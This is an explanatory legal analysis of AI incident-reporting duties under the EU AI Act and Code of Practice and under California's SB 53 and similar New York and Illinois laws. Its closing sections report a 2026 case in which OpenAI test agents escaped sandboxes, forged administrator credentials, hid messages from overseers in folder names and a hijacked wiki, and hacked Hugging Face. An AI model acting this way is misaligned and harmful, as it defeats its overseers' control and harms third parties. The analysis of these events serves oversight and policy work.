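Article 26 obliges deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about incidents. Article 55 creates no such duty for businesses that use a general-purpose model, and the model's provider may be several companies removed from the person who was harmed. The words "keep track of" in Article 55 therefore matter, because they prevent the provider from avoiding its duty by not looking for incidents.

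The Code requires providers to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also help users, companies that build on the model and other third parties report incidents to the provider or the authorities by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

Providers must also "consider" a list of monitoring methods, which include feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and searches of software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. The list also includes analysing logs of the model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, which works when the model runs on the provider's own servers. A provider that publishes a model's weights cannot see what other people do with their copies, so it will depend much more on news reports and complaints.

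### Where the Code reaches further than the Act

The Code covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four harms listed in Article 3(49). Its broad wording includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, defined as access to or transfer of weights or associated assets from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. A model copying its own weights to an outside server would qualify even if nobody had yet been harmed.

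It is doubtful whether the Code can do this. Under its glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over any other interpretation of a term, and the Act defines "serious incident". On a strict reading, the five-day limit would apply only to a breach that also caused one of the four harms. A cyberattack that wrecked a factory's equipment would then have to be reported within five days instead of 15, but theft of a model's weights would usually not be reportable. The theft would not meet the Commission's draft test for serious property damage, which requires that the owner can no longer use the item, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original intact.

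The broad reading is more likely to be what the drafters wanted. The Code expressly names theft of weights, and it is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. But a voluntary code cannot expand a legal duty. A signatory that failed to report a harmless theft of weights would break its commitment under the Code, though the Commission might struggle to show that it had broken Article 55.

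The Code also drops the requirement that something has gone wrong with an AI system. Article 3(49) refers to an "incident or malfunctioning", whereas the Code requires only that the model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the harm. This matters most for deliberate misuse. If a criminal gets a model to write an attack program and uses the program to shut down a hospital, the model was involved in the harm even though it may have worked as built.

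The Act's definition leaves out near misses, but the AI Office can still learn of them through Model Reports. Signatories must send it a Model Report before releasing a model, explaining why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds, and the Code gives near misses as an example of such grounds. The near miss can involve a competitor's model if that model is similar. Signatories need only complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time", but must send it to the AI Office within five business days of the company's final approval. A near miss that leaves the justification intact does not reach the AI Office.

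Signatories also commit to reporting throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. Under Article 2(8), however, the Act does not apply to testing or development before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

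### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

A signatory gains a recognised way to show that it complies with the law. Article 55(2) gives a presumption of conformity only to companies that comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission has requested from the EU's standards bodies. Until one is published, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. Descriptions of the Code often go further. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code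 of Practice*, for example, says that EU regulators assume that companies that follow the Code meet the corresponding legal requirements. In practice the difference may be small, since the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have judged the Code adequate.

A company that has not signed the Code is still bound by Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and it can propose its own deadlines. But if it took a month to report a death, it would have to explain why that was not undue delay when its competitors had promised to report within ten days. The Code is therefore likely to influence how the Commission treats all companies, at least for the harms the Act lists. A non-signatory would have a much better argument for not reporting stolen model weights, which the Act does not list.

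### Fines and the Commission's powers

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the gap gave providers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the rules. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an incident involving an older model may not be reportable yet.

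Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

Article 101 covers any infringement of the "relevant provisions" of the Act, so the Commission can fine a provider directly for not reporting under Article 55. Regulators have no similarly simple way to fine most providers of high-risk systems for not reporting.

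A missed report is hard to punish if nobody knows about the incident. The Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and it can fine a provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints against its provider, and the Act's panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to risks. The Commission can also test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the same access as the provider's own employees, including to the weights, and to make the provider turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Testing might confirm that a model is dangerous, but only documents and witnesses are likely to show that the provider knew of an incident and did not report it.

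In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health or safety and an apparent infringement of the Act. A late report would rarely create that kind of urgency by itself. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

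The Act is weaker at making a provider file an overdue incident report. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55. The Commission can request safety measures if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, and it can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. To get an overdue report, it would probably have to rely on a request for information and the threat of a fine.

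### Systems built on a provider's own model

Many companies that train these models also sell products based on them. Since the 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July, the AI Office has been solely responsible under Article 75 for supervising most of these products. The exceptions include critical infrastructure, regulated products, systems for the administration of justice, and systems provided by law enforcement bodies, border authorities and certain financial institutions.

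Serious incident reports about the high-risk systems among these go to the AI Office under Article 75(1a), with the Article 73 deadlines. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company whose own recruitment tool discriminates against applicants on a large scale may have to send the AI Office two reports on the same events, one about the system and one about the model. For an incident involving its general chatbot, it will normally have to send only the model report.

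The AI Office must promptly pass on what it learns about a high-risk system, but only to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. Under the ordinary rule, the report goes to the state where the incident occurred. If an American company with a representative in Ireland sold a tool that harmed people in Portugal, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not expressly require it to inform the Portuguese one.

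Articles 75a to 75d set out how the AI Office supervises these systems. It can inspect a company's premises, order the company to explain its systems and preserve data, bring in outside auditors, and make the company's promises legally binding. It must publish its decisions on such promises and on breaches, including the names of the companies and any penalties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

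The new Article 75c also introduces periodic penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, could owe up to €500,000 a day. The payments apply when a company resists an investigation or inspection, ignores a formal demand for information, or does not carry out a decision against it, which could include an order to file a missing report. They do not punish the original failure to report.

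For the models themselves, Article 101 lets the Commission impose only fines, although it mentions periodic penalty payments when listing the factors for setting the amount. So if a company refuses to hand over records about an incident, the AI Office can impose daily penalties when the records concern the company's recruitment tool, but not when they concern the model the tool runs on.

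## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires reports of only four kinds of critical safety incident. It usually would not require a report when a chatbot contributes to a user's death, though the company that trained the underlying model may have to report the same death to the EU's AI Office within ten days. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

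### The four kinds of incident

| Kind of incident | Harm that must have occurred |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changing or copying of, a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Catastrophic harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
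| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. For example, if a thief used a stolen model to attack a hospital nine months later and patients were hurt, the developer would have to report, provided it learned of the connection. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a report of the theft itself within five days. SB 53 also requires a report when loss of control causes even a slight injury, but it does not define "loss of control".

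The definition of catastrophic risk is longer. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above one of the two thresholds, in a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
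- evades the control of its developer or user

A model that killed 60 patients by giving them the wrong dose of a medicine would fit none of these unless it had also escaped control. Exactly 50 deaths would not meet the threshold. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count towards the billion dollars, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The definition excludes risks from information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

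The law is less clear about dangerous events that fall short of the threshold. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack on its own and the victims lose $200 million. On the stricter and more natural reading, the attack is not reportable unless it also fits another kind of incident, because a risk of a billion-dollar loss materialises only when the loss occurs. One could also argue that a catastrophic risk did materialise, because the attack might have cost billions, and that the $200 million is harm resulting from it.

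Deception would include a model falsifying the logs its overseers rely on while doing coding work inside the company, even if no harm resulted. The law exempts deception only in tests designed to provoke it, so deception during a test of some other ability, such as hacking, can still count. The harder condition is that the behaviour must show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The law gives no baseline for the increase, and the developer makes the first judgement. A company could therefore conclude that a model which hid one failed test from its overseers was dishonest but no more dangerous than before.

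### Deadlines

The ordinary 15-day report goes to Cal OES. The 24-hour warning of an imminent danger goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. A developer that has called the police should still send the ordinary report to Cal OES.

The 24-hour rule depends on the risk of future harm, so a death that has already happened, with no further danger, falls under the 15-day rule. Some summaries get this slightly wrong. The overview of duties in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) applies the 24-hour rule to incidents that involve death or serious bodily injury.

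The 24-hour rule also applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, and the model is interfering with a hospital's ventilators but has not yet hurt anyone. The rule would not apply unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The company would presumably call the hospital anyway, but the rule is weakest before anyone is hurt, when a warning could do the most good. It works better for continuing harm, such as when criminals have already injured people with a stolen model and seem likely to attack again.

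### What Cal OES receives

A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to name the model or describe its own response to the incident, both of which the EU's Code requires. Unlike a drug maker, it also has no duty to follow up.

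Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same mechanism. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Outsiders will seldom know enough to show that an incident qualifies, because that can depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, or on logs that only the company has.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and communicates in writing. SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a model is deployed to others, and a company may use its strongest model internally for months before then. The state could learn of a danger from the summaries before any incident, although the company writes both the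 assessment and the summary.

The exemption from California's public records law also covers these summaries and any reports from employees, whom the act protects against retaliation. Cal OES must restrict the material on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The agency or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

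From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to preserve, because few companies train models of this size and their serious incidents tend to reach the newspapers. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In a year with only two or three incidents, these limits may leave little to publish.

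### A duty for all, a fine for the largest

A developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The same penalty applies to making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, missing documents and failing to follow the company's own published safety framework.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a developer with $500 million or less in annual revenue must report incidents but cannot be fined under the law for failing to do so. This leaves a gap, because a start-up with billions in investment and no product could train a frontier model and still be exempt from the fine. The threshold uses revenue from the preceding calendar year and includes that of affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the fine by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

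A smaller developer might still face a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so the Attorney General could argue that failing to make a required report is unlawful under that statute. When the state sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law in November 2026, it asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At that rate, the penalty for one unreported incident would be trivial.

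Even a $1 million fine is small for the largest companies. It is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. SB 53 does not specify whether a report that is a month late counts as one violation or several. Bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive than the fine, but only if the incident becomes known.

### What counts as 10^26 operations

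SB 53 applies its computing threshold to foundation models, meaning general models trained on broad data. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, has become a large part of training. If a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered, although neither stage would be enough by itself.

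A frontier developer must also have itself used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A company that takes an openly available model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^24 to adapt it would apparently not be a frontier developer, even though the adapted model is a frontier model. The law does not specify whether the computing used to generate training data counts, which could matter for a small model trained on the output of a much larger one.

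A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. The partly trained model may not yet be a frontier model, because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than that many operations. If it is not, incidents involving it during training would not be reportable.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations, and many fall far below it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported this on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, according to ITHome's Chinese news report on the post, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, according to a company clarification noted by the forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, so it is broadly comparable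 with California's.

Anthropic very likely remains a frontier developer. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that a lower threshold would bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that some already are. But a developer must report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the law encourages reports for its other foundation models. If a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations deceived Anthropic's monitoring in a dangerous way, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report it, though it would require a report of the same behaviour in a model trained with twice as many operations.

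The compute threshold looked like a much better proxy in 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published that year, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most computing power, so a threshold would pick out the models that most needed scrutiny and spare start-ups the burden. The article acknowledged that computing power was an imperfect measure of risk and that the threshold would have to change, and predicted that it would rise as larger models proved safe.

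Since then, developers have been getting more capability from the same computing power. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If developers needed half as much computing power each year for the same capability, matching a model that just met California's threshold in 2025 would take only 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2027. A fixed threshold would not cover the newer model, and it would leave out more models of that strength every year.

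Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, where the EU presumes systemic risk. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The proposal would help, but the lower threshold would have the same defect once algorithms improved again. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

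Other measures have problems too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a common speed limit for the industry based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages such as reinforcement learning. Kaplan objected that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on a general capability index (137 against 149). A limit on loss would have applied to the weaker model first. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests after training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

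Computing power still has one practical advantage as a threshold. A company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts a training run, but it learns the model's abilities only later, when an incident may already have happened. Companies usually keep their computing figures secret for competitive reasons, as McCandlish acknowledges, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no specific power to demand training records. If a company doesn't report because it believes its model is below the threshold, the agency has few ways to check.

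California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Under the law, it should favour definitions that companies can apply before training and outsiders can verify. The legislature would have to pass any change.

### What the legislature cut

Before SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener wrote a broader bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and questioned whether computing power was the right basis for regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was written by an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the report's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53, although it also depends on a computing-power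 threshold.

Legislators narrowed the bill considerably on the way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes, which it attributes to opponents' concerns. Several of them weakened the reporting duty:

- The bill originally covered some foundation models below the computing threshold.
- Some kinds of critical safety incident did not originally require actual harm.
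- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, which put more companies beyond the reach of the fine.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

The legislature also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. But it strengthened the bill by lowering the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version set that threshold at more than 100 deaths and sent incident reports to the Attorney General instead of an emergency agency.

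Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. Anthropic and a large coalition of labour and AI safety groups also supported it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions, since the last amendments had appeared only the week before, so some listed supporters may not have been content with the final text.

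Those who accepted SB 53 had practical reasons. Governor Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, and business groups were still lobbying against this one. A law he would sign could establish the reporting channel, and later legislatures could widen it. According to McCandlish, Anthropic described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point when it supported the bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard, the cuts to the incident list did the most damage, because policymakers get no evidence from near misses that nobody has to report.

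### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and the rewritten version, S.8828, largely follows California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful, and the convergence as more important. One of the larger differences is the deadline for reporting incidents. By Hochul's account, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery.

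New York's three-day deadline and California's 15-day deadline can fall less than 12 days apart. Suppose a monitoring tool flags a model's behaviour on 1 March 2027, and the company determines on 10 March that this was a critical safety incident. New York's deadline would be 13 March. California's would be 16 March if the company discovered the incident when the tool flagged it, or 25 March if it discovered the incident when it made the determination. A company that takes a long time to make that determination delays its report in New York as well.

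New York's Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature first passed. As in California, the fines apply to large frontier developers. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. In California, an emergency agency and the Attorney General do the equivalent work.

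Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act is modelled in large part on the other two laws and includes a duty to report significant safety incidents. The act's main addition is an independent yearly audit of whether the largest developers follow their own safety frameworks. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it in later negotiations, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's records might find an incident the company had not reported, which would make failing to report riskier.

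The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, along with its whistleblower rules and required disclosures to the state, but its framework and audit obligations start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In 2027, Illinois will therefore have a reporting duty but no required audits that could check compliance with it.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement "nearly identical", though their reporting triggers are more alike than their deadlines. It would make sense for a developer covered by both California and New York to prepare every report to New York's stricter deadline, which may therefore become the working standard in both states. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard built up from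 the states, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

Using the same definitions also gives the laws the same gaps. If all three states rely on the same list of incidents and the same 10^26 threshold, none of them requires a report of a dangerous event involving a smaller model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument for letting companies choose their own safety methods but a weaker one for a narrow list of incidents, because a regulator that doesn't prescribe methods depends more on hearing about failures.

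### Changes in 2026 and federal pre-emption

California passed two related laws in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law widened SB 53's list of incidents or shortened its deadlines.

California is now considering a wider reporting duty. On 18 November the state published recommendations drawn up with four outside experts. They include expanded incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Rob Wiblin says in the podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that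 developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. That would close the gap in the hospital example, because the model's escape would itself be reportable.

None of this is law. Legislators return on 7 December 2026, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency bill would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Wiblin notes that Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats, though the requirement may still make the strictest version harder to pass.

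Federal law has not displaced SB 53. The act does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it or that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of frontier AI, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon and sees lawsuits as the bigger threat, at least to the stronger rules California is now considering.

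In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

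Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated standard can then comply with California's reporting section by meeting that standard. Because guidance qualifies, a voluntary federal standard could become binding on a developer that chose it, since failing to meet it would violate SB 53. The federal standard need not require a report to California, so Cal OES might never learn of an incident that a developer had properly reported to the federal government.

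## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 under each law

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. SB 53 and Article 55 of the AI Act both applied at the time. OpenAI told the public and the European Commission what had happened. SB 53 probably did not require a report, and whether the AI Act did is disputed.

### From the first warning to the disclosures

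According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), the events began during training runs in May. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's actions can affect. Many sandboxes had no internet access and no way for agents (running copies of a model, each with its own task) to contact each other. On 12 May an agent left a note for others on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May an agent had used the same server to reach the internet.

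A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July heavy agent activity brought the server down, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' message board or what it meant. They had the server rebuilt, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and a way to exchange messages. They were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next few days the agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

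Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 recorded actions by an autonomous AI system and said the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the activity at Hugging Face ended. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

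In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. In its August account, OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to early signals. Its tools for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

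The intrusion did limited damage at Hugging Face, which had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. The company later said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. There are no reports of injuries.

OpenAI's description of the models also changed. On 21 July it named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release. According to its August account, the prototype did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Whether a model is on the market matters a good deal under EU law.

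### The four triggers in SB 53

Three of SB 53's four triggers require death, injury or enormous damage, so they are fairly easy to rule out.

The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July. Even if they reached a model's weights there, nobody was hurt as a result, so the trigger for access to weights is not met. The loss-of-control trigger is not met for the same reason, although OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" about loss of control.

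The agents' conduct comes much closer to the definition of a catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below the law's thresholds. OpenAI would have had to report only on the looser reading, under which the risk can materialise before the full loss occurs, and only if a break-in at a company that hosts other people's models could foreseeably have cost a billion dollars. That interpretation is strained, though not absurd.

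The remaining trigger is deception of the developer, which applies only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". SB 53's other triggers have no such exclusion, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is misleading in its claim that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. If one of the agents had caused an injury during the same test, OpenAI would have had to report it as a loss of control.

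The exclusion probably does not apply even to deception, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking skills rather than deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the clause the same way. They still think OpenAI arguably did not have to report, because the trigger has two other conditions that are hard to meet.

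One is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could find no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but the August account provides some. The agents forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's internal server and disguised their messages to each other as folder names. Forging credentials is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and it defeated a control. The disguised messages are weaker evidence, because folder names may have been the only place left to store them after OpenAI rebuilt the server.

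The other condition is that the behaviour demonstrates a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases its potential for harm and this incident was far from mass injury. But OpenAI wrote that its models had reached a level of capability that could allow real loss of control, and it delayed its largest training runs in response. A cautious company could have filed a report based on that description. OpenAI probably did not have to, though this is a much closer call than KQED's account suggests.

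Whether SB 53 applies also depends on whether the models were above its computing threshold. OpenAI's description of the research prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol does not settle this.

If a report was due, the deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. SB 53 reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI sent one. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

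A report would have told the state very little anyway, since SB 53 requires only a few basic facts. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would also want to know, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings and how quickly OpenAI told the victim. OpenAI voluntarily answered several of these questions in August. Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 a strong law, that he had worked to produce something the governor would sign, and that the work was not finished.

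### Did the EU require a report?

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials described this as bilateral contact and did not say that OpenAI had filed a formal report under Article 55.

The OpenAI incident report that the Commission confirmed in September concerned a different event. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The Commission would not say when it received the report and has not named the provision under which OpenAI filed it.

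Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable. That conclusion holds only if the event counts as a serious incident and the research exemption does not apply.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, helps with the first. It calls for a report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its initial report would have been due by 25 July. The company had spoken to the Commission by then, but that conversation may not have covered the seven points an initial report must contain.

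Without the Code, the intrusion is reportable only if it fits one of the four harms in Article 3(49). Nobody was hurt, and no critical infrastructure suffered irreversible disruption. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, which could conceivably count as serious harm to property, but the servers were soon working again. A breach of data protection law could count as an infringement of fundamental rights, but Hugging Face found little sign that customers' data was affected beyond the five datasets. The case for a reporting duty is therefore rather weak under the definition alone, so whether a duty exists depends heavily on whether a voluntary code can add cyberattacks to the list.

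The second obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development until a model is placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI was testing a prototype that it never intended to sell. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting in the real world once they left the sandbox. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend to run a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

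The Commission has suggested another way around the exemption. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including testing of this kind, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This is hard to reconcile with recital 97 of the Act, under which a developer's obligations should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission may have a point, since an attack on another company hardly looks like a purely internal process, but it would be odd to treat a model's escape as placing it on the market.

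Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case does not give companies legal certainty. Lagodinsky thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argued that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" around an agent that leaves a controlled environment.

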